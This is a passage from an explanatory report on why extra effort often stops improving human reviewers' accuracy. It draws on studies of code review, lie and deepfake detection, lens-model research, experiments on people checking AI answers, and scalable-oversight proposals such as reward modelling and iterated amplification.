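Developers who work with agents report that the amount of code makes it hard to review, and that the code itself is hard to judge. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 of these developers in August and September 2026. It found that 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, 51% said it was hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. The developers were volunteers, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The percentages also reflect what developers find hard and don't measure how many defects they miss.

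The 69% and the 51% reflect different limits. Reviewers with too much code could find more defects if they had time to read all of it, but they may miss defects that are hard to recognise however long they read. In an invented example, an agent writes 3,000 lines a day, with defects spread evenly through the code, and a reviewer reads 150 lines an hour, which is about the pace of Dunsmore's students. One reading catches 65% of the defects in the code it covers, and a second raises that to 70%.

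| How the team spends its time | Reviewer hours | Share of all defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reads half the code once | 10 | 32.5% |
| Reads half the code twice | 20 | 35% |
| Reads all the code once | 20 | 65% |
| Reads all the code twice | 40 | 70% |

A team that can read only half of the code benefits greatly from ten more hours if it spends them on the unread half. Once it has read everything, another 20 hours adds only five percentage points. Hiring more reviewers therefore makes sense while some of the code is unread, but after that it is an expensive way to make a small improvement. In either case, automated tests and formal proofs can take over some of the reading (see "What to use when more human effort will not help").

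The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* faced the second limit. Each had a single short function to check and decided when to stop, yet together they missed 61% of the silent defects. A manager who knew only that reviewers were missing defects might have blamed their workload.

Some of an agent's actions never appear in the code. An agent may ask for permission to delete files or read passwords while it works, and a reviewer who studies only the finished code won't see the effects. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Spending more time on the code would not fix this, because the team needs to spend that time on the agent's permission requests.

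A team can find out which limit it faces by tracing the defects that reach its users. If most of them come from code that nobody read properly, the team needs more reviewing time or less code. If most come from code that a reviewer studied and approved, the team should look at what that reviewer checked before adding more reviewing time.

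## Working out why extra effort has stopped helping

Suppose a team tests its reviewers and finds that spending ten more minutes per case no longer makes them more accurate. Another kind of effort may still work, but which kind depends on why the extra time stopped helping. Tired reviewers need a break, while reviewers who have misunderstood a rule need someone to explain it. The table lists seven possible causes. In it, a *cue* is an observable feature that may indicate the right answer, such as mismatched earrings in a fake portrait.

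| Cause | Sign | Effort that could still work |
|---|---|---|
| The material has no usable cues | Specialists and software do no better with the same material | Research that brings in new evidence |
| Judges overlook or misread the cues | Someone else does much better with the same material, or the judges do worse than chance | Training on those cues, with practice |
| Judges lack background knowledge | Mistakes cluster on cases that need a particular rule or fact | Training, research or a specialist |
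| Judges are inconsistent | They change their verdicts when a case comes back | More judges, or a fixed procedure |
| Judges are tired | Sensitivity (d′) falls during a session and recovers after a break | Shorter sessions with more people |
| A first impression has stuck | Fresh judges do better with the same evidence | A second judge who has not seen the first verdict |
| Judges get no feedback | Experience does not help, but practice with answers does | Practice on cases from an answer key |

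### Running the tests

The easiest test is to give reviewers some of their old cases again without telling them. If they often reverse their own verdicts, some of their mistakes are random. Random mistakes can reduce accuracy more than people expect. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes an experiment by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality-test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments and applied it to new patients. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they weighed the scores the same way every time.

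If the queue is in random order, the team can also compare d′ early and late in a session. A count of flagged cases is not enough, because it can fall when d′ has hardly changed, as it did when the English mammogram readers recalled fewer women as a session went on. If d′ does fall, the team should have someone fresh do the extra minutes of review.

To test for missing knowledge, the team can teach half of the reviewers a rule they may not understand, then compare the two halves on new cases. The teaching should include practice in applying the rule, because the emissions reviewers had the rules on every screen and still missed most of the errors that depended on them.

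First impressions are harder to detect because people do not notice their influence. Kahneman and Klein give an example in which one group is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group is asked the same question about $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. Their estimates can differ by as much as $35,000, yet people confidently deny that the starting figure affected them. A high figure brings expensive cars to mind, so even someone who then thinks carefully is working from a skewed sample. A team can test for a similar effect by showing the AI's answer to half of its reviewers before they give a verdict and withholding it from the other half until they have given theirs. The section "What extra research does when people check an AI's answers" explains how such beliefs become entrenched.

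The hardest question is whether the material contains any usable cues. If a specialist or a program judges it well, it does, but their failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, showed 1,901 students short videos, half of them deepfakes. The students were right 63% of the time, while the better of two automatic detectors scored 49%. Anyone who had tried only the detectors might have concluded that the videos contained no usable cues.

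### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model*, from 1952, helps separate poor cues from poor use of good ones. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates it with doctors who judged the severity of a cancer from biopsy slides. The cues are the features of each slide, and the truth is how long the patient lived. A researcher fits two statistical models to the same cues, one to predict how long patients live and the other to predict the doctor's judgment. Each model adds up the cues, giving each one a fixed weight.

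An equation from 1964 links the two models to the doctor's accuracy:

achievement = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- **Achievement** is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. It is 1 for perfect judgment and 0 for judgments unrelated to the truth.
- **Re** is *predictability*, the correlation between the truth and the best prediction that the cues allow.
- **Rs** is *consistency*, the correlation between the person's judgments and the model of those judgments. It falls when the person weighs the same cues differently from case to case.
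- **G** is *matching*, the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is 1 when the person gives the cues the right relative weights, and negative when the person tends to read them backwards.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It rises above 0 if the person uses a valid cue that the researcher left out, or combines the cues in a useful way that a weighted sum cannot capture.
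- **√(1−Re²)** and **√(1−Rs²)** measure how much of the truth and of the judgments the models leave unexplained.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled these statistics for 259 tasks. On average, Re was 0.79, Rs was 0.80 and G was 0.81, while C was only 0.05. People's average achievement was 0.55. If they had applied their own weights with perfect consistency, it would have risen to about 0.64, the average of G × Re.

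In a task with much weaker cues, Re might be 0.3. If a judge relies only on those cues and adds them up, C is 0 and the second half of the equation disappears. Achievement is then G × 0.3 × Rs, which is 0.19 when G and Rs are both 0.8. Training might raise G to 1 and great care might raise Rs to 1, but neither can go higher, so achievement cannot exceed 0.3.

That limit is low. Suppose half of an AI's answers are wrong, and the combined score from the cues follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers. Even a judge who used those cues perfectly would have a d′ of about 0.63 and get about 62% of the verdicts right. To do better, the judge needs evidence from outside the list, such as the document that the AI claims to be quoting.

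### Do lie catchers use the wrong cues?

Psychologists have offered two explanations for why people are bad at spotting lies. People may look for the wrong things, in which case teaching them better cues should help. Or liars and honest people may behave so similarly that even the right cues are nearly useless.

Surveys suggest that people look for the wrong signs of lying, but *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found that people do not judge in the way they say they do. In 51 of 58 countries, the sign people mentioned most often involved the liar's gaze, although gaze aversion is not a valid sign. In people's actual verdicts, eye contact had only a weak correlation with being judged a liar (−0.15), while seeming incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49) had much stronger ones.

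They then checked whether the cues that influence judges are also the ones that indicate lying. Across 57 cues, the correlation between a cue's link to verdicts and its link to actual lying was 0.59. In 25 groups of speakers for whom researchers had measured both links, it was 0.72. Judges therefore mostly rely on the right cues but give them too much weight. The average cue had a correlation of about 0.25 with verdicts and only 0.09 with lying.

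Finally, Hartwig and Bond put their averages into the lens model equation, assuming that C was 0:

0.21 = 0.36 (Re) × 0.63 (Rs) × 0.93 (G)

Changing one number at a time shows where the accuracy is lost:

| Change | Achievement |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Judges give the cues the right weights (G = 1) | 0.23 |
| Judges are perfectly consistent (Rs = 1) | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.36 |
| Cues are as informative as in the average task in Karelaia and Hogarth (Re = 0.79) | 0.46 |

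Hartwig and Bond concluded that lie catchers fail mainly because the cues to lying are weak, and that people rarely rely on the wrong cues. They recommended using better interviewing to make liars and honest people behave more differently, rather than teaching judges which signs to look for.

The 0.93 is less certain than it looks because Hartwig and Bond could not measure G in individual studies. They calculated it from the other three averages, which came from different sets of studies. If C was slightly above 0, as in other research, they found that G would be between 0.73 and 0.86. Even at 0.73, perfect weights would raise achievement only to about 0.27, so their main conclusion still holds.

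However, inconsistency may matter more than the equation suggests. Some of the judgments in these studies were averages, such as the percentage of viewers who thought a speaker was lying. Averaging removes much of the randomness in individual verdicts, so Rs for a single judge is probably below 0.63. Inconsistency might also help explain why training has a modest benefit even though people already favour roughly the right cues. Training could make them apply those cues more consistently.

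The cues are also weaker in some settings than in others. Across 59 analyses, the middle half of the Re values ran from 0.24 to 0.65. In most of the experiments, nobody challenged the speakers on details or confronted them with evidence. Doing so might have produced clearer cues.

### When people misread cues that are there

People can also judge poorly when the material contains enough information to judge well. When Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed 2,203 students still pictures of real and fake faces, the students were right 49% of the time and a software detector was right 97% of the time. The detector's accuracy shows that the pictures contained information that could tell real faces from fake ones. It does not show that training would help people, because software can pick up patterns that people cannot see.

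A lens-model study by Miller and colleagues gives better evidence, because it used features that people can see. PsyPost's *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* (2023) reports that viewers took well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces to be human, although these features were more typical of the AI faces. They also judged memorable faces less likely to be human, although the human faces were more memorable. In the equation's terms, viewers gave some useful cues the wrong sign.

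Accuracy below chance is a strong clue to this kind of mistake, because people with no information would score about 50%. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found a d′ of −0.49 among ordinary viewers, where 0 is chance. In a separate group who had first spent about five minutes studying typical faults and practising with feedback, d′ was −0.07. The training apparently stopped people from being misled without teaching them to spot the fakes. Among people with exceptional skill at recognising faces, d′ was 0.02 without the training and 0.74 with it.

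However, whether a cue suggests that a face is real or fake can depend on the software that generated the fakes. Miller and colleagues used faces from StyleGAN2. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* tested faces from a newer kind of generator, and its participants judged real faces to be real more often than they judged fake faces to be real.

The lens model can also locate a problem that overall accuracy doesn't explain. In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, nurses judged simulated patients less accurately than written cases. Their consistency was the same in both, but G was lower with the simulated patients. Telling these nurses to be more careful would probably have achieved little, but practice in reading a patient's signs might have helped.

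### Why experience helps in some professions

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick decisions were often good. They expected to disagree about experts but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. In lens-model terms, Re must be high enough for the cues to be worth learning, and feedback must let people improve G.

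Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. One of the researchers and a colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and created a course for new nurses. A team with one unusually good reviewer could try to identify that reviewer's cues in the same way and teach them to others.

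Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. In one large study, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because distant events depend on too many accidents. In 1992 Shanteau reported that experienced livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts performed well, while experienced stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did not.

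Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Whatever a reviewer's job title, a manager should ask whether they have had the chance to learn this particular task. English mammogram readers have that chance, while police officers judging suspects have much weaker cues and often get no feedback.

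It would be circular to call an environment irregular only because its experts perform badly, and then to explain their bad performance by the irregularity. Measuring Re separately avoids this, and Hartwig and Bond's figure of 0.36 is independent evidence that there is little to learn from a speaker's behaviour.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, if a team reviewing AI output treats every approval as correct until someone complains, reviewers will mistake unnoticed errors for successes.

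Even honest feedback may not be enough when cues are weak. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's use of cues improved more when researchers told them how the cues related to the truth. They found no evidence that just revealing the right answer after each case helped, although the studies they compared differed in other ways. This may be because, as in the earlier example, a perfect judge of cues with an Re of 0.3 would still be wrong in 38% of cases, and might abandon a sound approach after a run of bad luck. Reviewers on such a task should see which features predicted errors across many cases, as well as their own scores.

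### Likely causes in the five fields

The middle column lists causes with fairly direct support. The causes in the right column are inferences that fit the results but need separate tests.

| Task | Supported by evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detection | Weak cues; some inconsistency | Too little feedback |
| Deepfake detection | Misread cues in older fake portraits | Cues that vanish as generators improve |
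| Radiology | Misread cues, since readers look at many of the lesions they miss; fatigue on very long shifts | No usable cues in the faintest cases |
| Wine tasting | Inconsistency | No feedback, because nobody can show a judge the right score |
| Code review | Overlooked cues, since asking reviewers to look for security flaws helps | Missing knowledge of other files or of what the code should do; fatigue |

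## What extra research does when people check an AI's answers

When Recchia and colleagues had people research an AI's answers, their final accuracy was no higher than if they had accepted every answer unread. They also became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Yet when an answer gives few clues to whether it is right, research should have a better chance of helping than any other kind of effort, because it adds information from elsewhere, such as a textbook or the original document.

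### Twenty minutes of research per answer

Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each judged the same 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Few had any background in these subjects. Every question had two possible answers, and GPT-4 had picked the right one for 36 of the 48. The freelancers knew only that the AI was right most of the time.

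For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read the AI's answer and reasoning, revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave final estimates. Half the participants, chosen at random, also received six AI-written suggestions about what to look up. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers.

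| Group | Correct after research | Spread between people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| Saw the AI's answer and research suggestions | 73% | 6 points |
| Saw no AI answers (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| For comparison: accepting every AI answer unread | 75% | 0 points |

If the 106 participants used the full 20 minutes on each of the 48 questions, they spent about 1,700 hours on research. The small spread in the top row suggests that most people stayed close to the AI's answers, because chance alone would produce a spread of about 6 points if people judged the questions independently.

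People's estimates improved. Among those without the suggestions, reading the AI's answer multiplied the odds they gave the correct answer by about 1.5, and doing the research multiplied them by another 2.2. But some of this improvement required no skill at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so anyone who always became more confident in its answer would, on average, have given the correct answer higher odds. Participants did slightly better than that because they moved less toward the AI's answer when it was wrong.

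The ten people who worked without AI are too few to show whether seeing its answers helped. Their true average could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 82%, and the researchers did not assign people to this group at random. Two of them got 90% and 88% right, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others got 50% and 58%. Scores in the group were spread about twice as widely as luck would produce, so some people may be much better at research than others. A team could check this by giving its best performers a second set of questions.

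The research suggestions may have failed because many of them were poor. For the questions the AI got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Even among the suggestions the AI had marked as high priority, only 55% met that standard. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much good guidance could help.

The suggestions may even have lowered scores at first. Among the first 67 participants, those who received them scored 72%, compared with 74% for the others. Among the remaining 39, those who received them scored 75% and the others 74%. Before the second round, the researchers introduced a $15 bonus for each correct answer and told people they could stop early or continue past 20 minutes. Few people chose to research for longer. Because the researchers made both changes together and did not randomise them, the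 comparison can't show what effect either had.

### Why people became surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to look for and favour information that fits what they already believe. A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to contrary evidence. One participant who found nothing to contradict a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

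This reasoning can be sensible. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer knows that an AI is right 75% of the time. Her research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, by mistake, for 5% of right ones. When she finds no contradiction, she should raise her confidence in the AI's answer from 75% to 80%. She will therefore become slightly more confident in most of the wrong answers, even if she is unbiased.

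But her average confidence in the wrong answers should still fall. It rises to 80% for the 70% of wrong answers that her search doesn't contradict and drops to 33% for the other 30%, for an average of 66%. In the real experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose. This suggests that people gave too much weight to finding no contradiction, or that what they found online was misleading. The second possibility is hard to rule out because everyone judged the same 12 wrong answers, so a few unusually deceptive questions could have had a large effect.

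An experiment at Google DeepMind shows more directly how an AI's conclusions can mislead people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini, and showed different groups different parts of another AI's fact-check. The figures below are for the sentences where the fact-checking AI's confidence in its verdict was lowest.

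People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did better than unaided people when the verdict was right, but worse when it was wrong. People who saw only the search results and quotations the AI had gathered did better than unaided people when the AI's verdict was right (79% against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong (64% against 62%).

### Questioning the AI

A reviewer can also investigate an answer by questioning the AI that gave it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that made this look promising. It used a design called *sandwiching*, in which the AI is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get good answers out of the AI without expert help, and their answers are graded against the experts' answers.

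One task used multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. The other used questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. Participants could chat with the AI as much as they liked, but in the story task they had to do so within the five minutes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
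| AI alone, with the best prompting method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the AI | 75% | 77% |

These results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person in each group who had outperformed the AI without help, because the design requires people who know less than the AI. Excluding them makes sense for the study's purpose, but it makes it harder to see when an AI's help adds nothing.

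Participants thought cross-examining the AI had helped. They asked it for separate facts, restarted the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself, and asked it whether each possible answer was true or false. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that longer ones were associated with worse answers on the exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger AI, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

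As with reviewers' logs, this may only mean that people spent longer on harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people succeeded simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answer on the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole gain. Suppose that people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the AI's answer on the other 57% of the questions, and the AI is right on 57% of those, their total is

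0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

This matches the 75% that people scored with the AI, even though it assumes they never caught a mistake. The match is partly luck. The AI probably did worse on the questions that people found hard. If so, some real checking must have made up the difference. But the 75% alone is not evidence that people could judge the AI's answers on subjects they didn't know.

The story questions need a different explanation, because nobody could have known the answers beforehand and the length of the conversation made no difference. Participants answering these questions asked the AI for quotations and looked for them in the text. The reviewers who check figures against company reports are in a similar position, since they also have the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who could consult supporting material judged between 81% and 86% of an AI's answers correctly,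 with no statistically significant difference between three ways of presenting that material.

### Questions that people could not answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues tested their explanation in an earlier experiment, using questions that people were unlikely to know the answers to. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions from the same fields as in the research experiment. The participants questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for a median of about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up elsewhere. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

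People were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% of the time afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's initial answers. On the questions the AI got wrong, they were right only 72 times out of 192, or 38%. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI gave the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it said. Catching contradictions may work less well with newer models if their mistakes are more consistent.

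Half of the participants first read an AI-written argument for each answer, a very short form of debate. They ended at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments made people more cautious about the AI. Those who read them raised the odds they gave its initial answer by a factor of about 2.9 during the task, compared with 5 for the others. They were also clearly more accurate when that answer was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

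Telling people about a £6 bonus made no detectable difference, but this was a poor test of whether pay helps. To earn the bonus, a participant had to question the AI well enough that a second AI, by imitating the conversation, became at least ten percentage points more accurate on new questions. Nobody earned it, and it did not depend on whether participants' own answers were right.

People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues, it found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI,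 and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall loss or gain.

Comparing assisted reviewers with unassisted ones is therefore not enough for a team. A rise from 55% to 71% can leave reviewers below the score they would get by accepting everything. Those reviewers may still be worth having if missed errors do far more harm than false alarms.

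### Pay and practice in newer experiments

Experiments with newer AI systems suggest that pay can change how much people rely on an AI without making them better at checking it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They deliberately used an AI that was almost always wrong about these details, although some leading models got many of them right. Participants could always answer "I don't know".

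In one of their experiments, with 812 people, those without the AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, while those who could consult it answered only 10% correctly. Average confidence was 30 without the AI and 76 with it. Other participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. With these incentives, people who could consult the AI got 17% right, still far below the 33% for people without it.

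The payment seems to have helped partly by making people consult the AI less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. This helped because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the same caution would probably lower accuracy with an AI that was usually right. A manager who offers a bonus should therefore track false alarms as well as errors caught.

Jain and colleagues tested a larger bonus on a fact-checking task in which people could search the web. Participants who got at least 80% of their verdicts right earned double their hourly pay. The bonus made no detectable difference to unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences, which was 69% with the bonus and 67% without it. It may have helped on the sentences that the AI had misjudged, where unaided accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, but this result was only just statistically significant and was one of several comparisons. When people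 could see the AI's verdict and reasoning, the bonus did not stop them from following the AI when it was wrong.

In two pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), people answered questions alone or with a chatbot. Accuracy was about three percentage points higher in the pilot with small payments for correct answers, but the participants in the two pilots may also have differed in other ways.

Practice looks more promising. In Jain and colleagues' study, the average accuracy of unaided fact-checkers rose from 75% in the first round to 83% in a later one, by which time many of them had more practice. Some of the rise may have come from weaker participants dropping out. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people saw the correct answer after every question but were only 0.7 points more accurate in the second half of the task than in the first. Fact-checkers repeat much the same procedure on every sentence,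 whereas less of what people learn from one exam question helps with the next when the subjects are unrelated.

### What a direct test of research time would vary

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) varied time by putting people under pressure to answer quickly. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles and could consult an AI that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first, accuracy rose by 25 points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. A wrong AI still lowered accuracy under time pressure, and also when people received payment and feedback for each puzzle. The experiments did not test whether an extra half-hour would help someone who is already working without pressure. Neither did *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), which gave everyone the same four-minute limit to judge an AI's answer.

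The benefit of more time depends on why people miss errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises along an exponential curve, like the effort curve described earlier. If finding an error takes 20 minutes on average, 20 minutes of research would find 63% of errors. For an AI that is wrong 25% of the time, that would raise accuracy from 75% to about 91%, if people rejected no right answers. Recchia and colleagues' participants reached 74%. The AI's errors may have taken much longer than 20 minutes to find, in which case more time would help, or some may have been impossible for a non-expert to find. Participants may also have rejected right answers, which the model leaves out.

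An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by randomly varying two things:

- **research time**, for example none, 5, 20 or 60 minutes per question;
- **when people see the AI's answer**, before the research or after it.

If reviewers' accuracy on wrong answers kept rising up to 60 minutes, they would need more time. If it levelled off early only among people who had seen the AI's answer first, hiding the answer would be the better remedy. If it levelled off early in both groups, the team would need specialists or better sources. The researchers could vary pay separately. They should use a current model, because both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments used 2023 models. A newer model would make fewer mistakes on the same questions, but the remaining ones might be harder to find.

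Such a test would take a lot of work. If people now recognise 38% of an AI's wrong answers and the researchers want to detect a rise to 48%, they would need about 380 independent judgments of wrong answers for each amount of time, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If one answer in four is wrong, that means about 1,500 questions, or 500 hours of work in the 20-minute group alone. A higher share of wrong answers would reduce the work, but participants might notice and start to distrust the AI, and the results would then be a poor guide to how people check an AI that is usually right.

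## Oversight proposals that break a task into parts or give the human more help

When more research time and bigger bonuses don't make reviewers better at checking an AI, the alternative is to change their task. AI safety researchers have proposed splitting hard questions into easier ones and having a second AI help with the checking. These methods can save a lot of human work, but each still relies on a person, or an AI trained to imitate one, to judge something correctly.

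### Four questions to ask about a proposal

A team can find out how far a proposal depends on better human judgment by asking:

1. At which steps does a person judge something?
2. How accurate does the person have to be at each step?
3. What should make them that accurate?
4. What happens if more effort makes them no more accurate?

Suppose a team that checks company reports is given a tool that shows each figure beside the table it came from. A reviewer still has to decide whether the figure matches the table and whether it follows the reporting rules. The tool should help with matching, because the reviewer no longer has to search for the table. It would not help a reviewer who misunderstands the rules, so the team would still need training or a specialist for that decision.

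### Longer or better-paid review

Plain human feedback usually relies on a *reward model*, a second program that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people rating the answers make mistakes, the obvious remedy is to give them more time or money.

Raters can make many mistakes without ruining the training. If they prefer the better of two answers 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the reward model can learn the right preference from enough comparisons. But if they prefer the worse answer 60% of the time on some kind of question, more comparisons teach the AI to give bad answers to those questions more often. To fix this, longer review would have to make raters right more than half the time on those questions. Improving their accuracy on other questions would not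 be enough.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They accept that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, but think it holds again if the AI also has to explain its answer. The assumption also fits lying poorly, since almost anyone can tell a lie but people detect lies only slightly better than chance. Even where judging is easier than producing, more time or pay may not improve the judgment. Teams that pay for longer reviews are assuming that the extra time will help, often without saying so.

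*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared AI reviewers with OpenAI contractors at finding bugs planted in short pieces of code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python, and they could run the code and look things up. They also had plenty of time, and took a median of about 50 minutes per piece. The AI reviewers caught many more of the bugs, even though the people who planted the bugs had tried to choose ones that an AI would sometimes miss.

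The contractors often lacked specialist knowledge, such as how a particular software library worked, and might not have gained it in another 50 minutes. They also wrote fewer comments than the AI, so some may have stopped looking too soon. The experiment didn't vary how much time they had, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Careful judgments take time, so a developer might collect a few of them along with many quick ones, and train a model to predict what people would conclude after thinking for longer. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset for testing this, with about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people.

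Some questions called for rough estimates, such as whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. People gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next 60, and had another 180 for a final answer. They could not look anything up. Other questions were about whether a politician's statement was true. For these, people could search the web, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

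The dataset disappointed its creators for three reasons:

- **Slow judgments were too similar to fast ones.** They were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped.
- **People's skills were hard to tell apart from luck.** The researchers could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good at the estimates, so a model had little to learn from who was answering.
- **There were too few questions.** With fewer than 2,500 of each kind, the models could not learn which questions people find hard.

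Fast judgments replaced slow ones fairly well. For the estimates, the best model's squared error was 29% lower than if it had always predicted 50%. When the training data included only about 3% of the slow judgments, the best model's error was still 19% lower. For the political statements, the reductions were 10% and 7%. But fast judgments are bound to predict slow ones well when people hardly change their minds.

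The method depends on the person's slow judgment, which time and research are supposed to make accurate. Evans and colleagues expect slow judgments to be more reliable, and they recommend that future tests use tasks on which each bit of extra work improves the answer a little. That is sensible for testing the method, but the method is less useful on tasks where judgment has already levelled off, because the model would learn to predict conclusions that are hardly better than first guesses.

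### Splitting a question among many short judgments

With *iterated amplification*, no one needs to think for a long time. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives them to copies of an AI, and combines the answers. Developers train the AI to produce the combined answer directly. The improved AI can then help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. To save human time, another model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

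For example, to compare two designs for a city's transport system, the person might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption. Someone must then decide how to weigh a lower cost against serving fewer people, and the AI is meant to learn such value judgments from how the person combines the answers.

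*Factored cognition* is the more general idea that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small pieces, with a different person working on each for perhaps 15 minutes. It needs subquestions that people can answer well in that time, and a safe way to combine the answers. It doesn't need any one reviewer's accuracy to keep improving after 15 minutes.

Christiano and colleagues say their main assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of an AI can do better than one copy alone. The team can be slow and wasteful as long as its answers are at least slightly better, because the AI can learn from even a small improvement. They also point out that organisations often outperform individuals.

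They tested the training on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The AI learned all five almost as quickly as when it was trained on correct answers. But the researchers acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up real problems, because a hand-written program took the human's place.

Some problems may be very hard to split. Nobody could have turned the newborn-care nurses' judgment of infections into questions for other people until researchers had identified the cues the nurses used. A student who solves a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually spent weeks getting used to the concepts. Fifteen minutes is not enough for that, and it isn't clear that a hundred people with 15 minutes each could solve the problem between them.

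### How mistakes in the parts affect the whole

Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 subquestions and is wrong if any of the answers is wrong. If people get each one right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 99% accuracy it is 82%. For a 95% chance that all 20 are right, they would need about 99.7% accuracy on each.

Asking several people each subquestion changes this a great deal, provided that they don't all make the same mistakes:

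| Who answers each subquestion | Accuracy on each | All 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| One person who is right 95% of the time | 95% | 36% |
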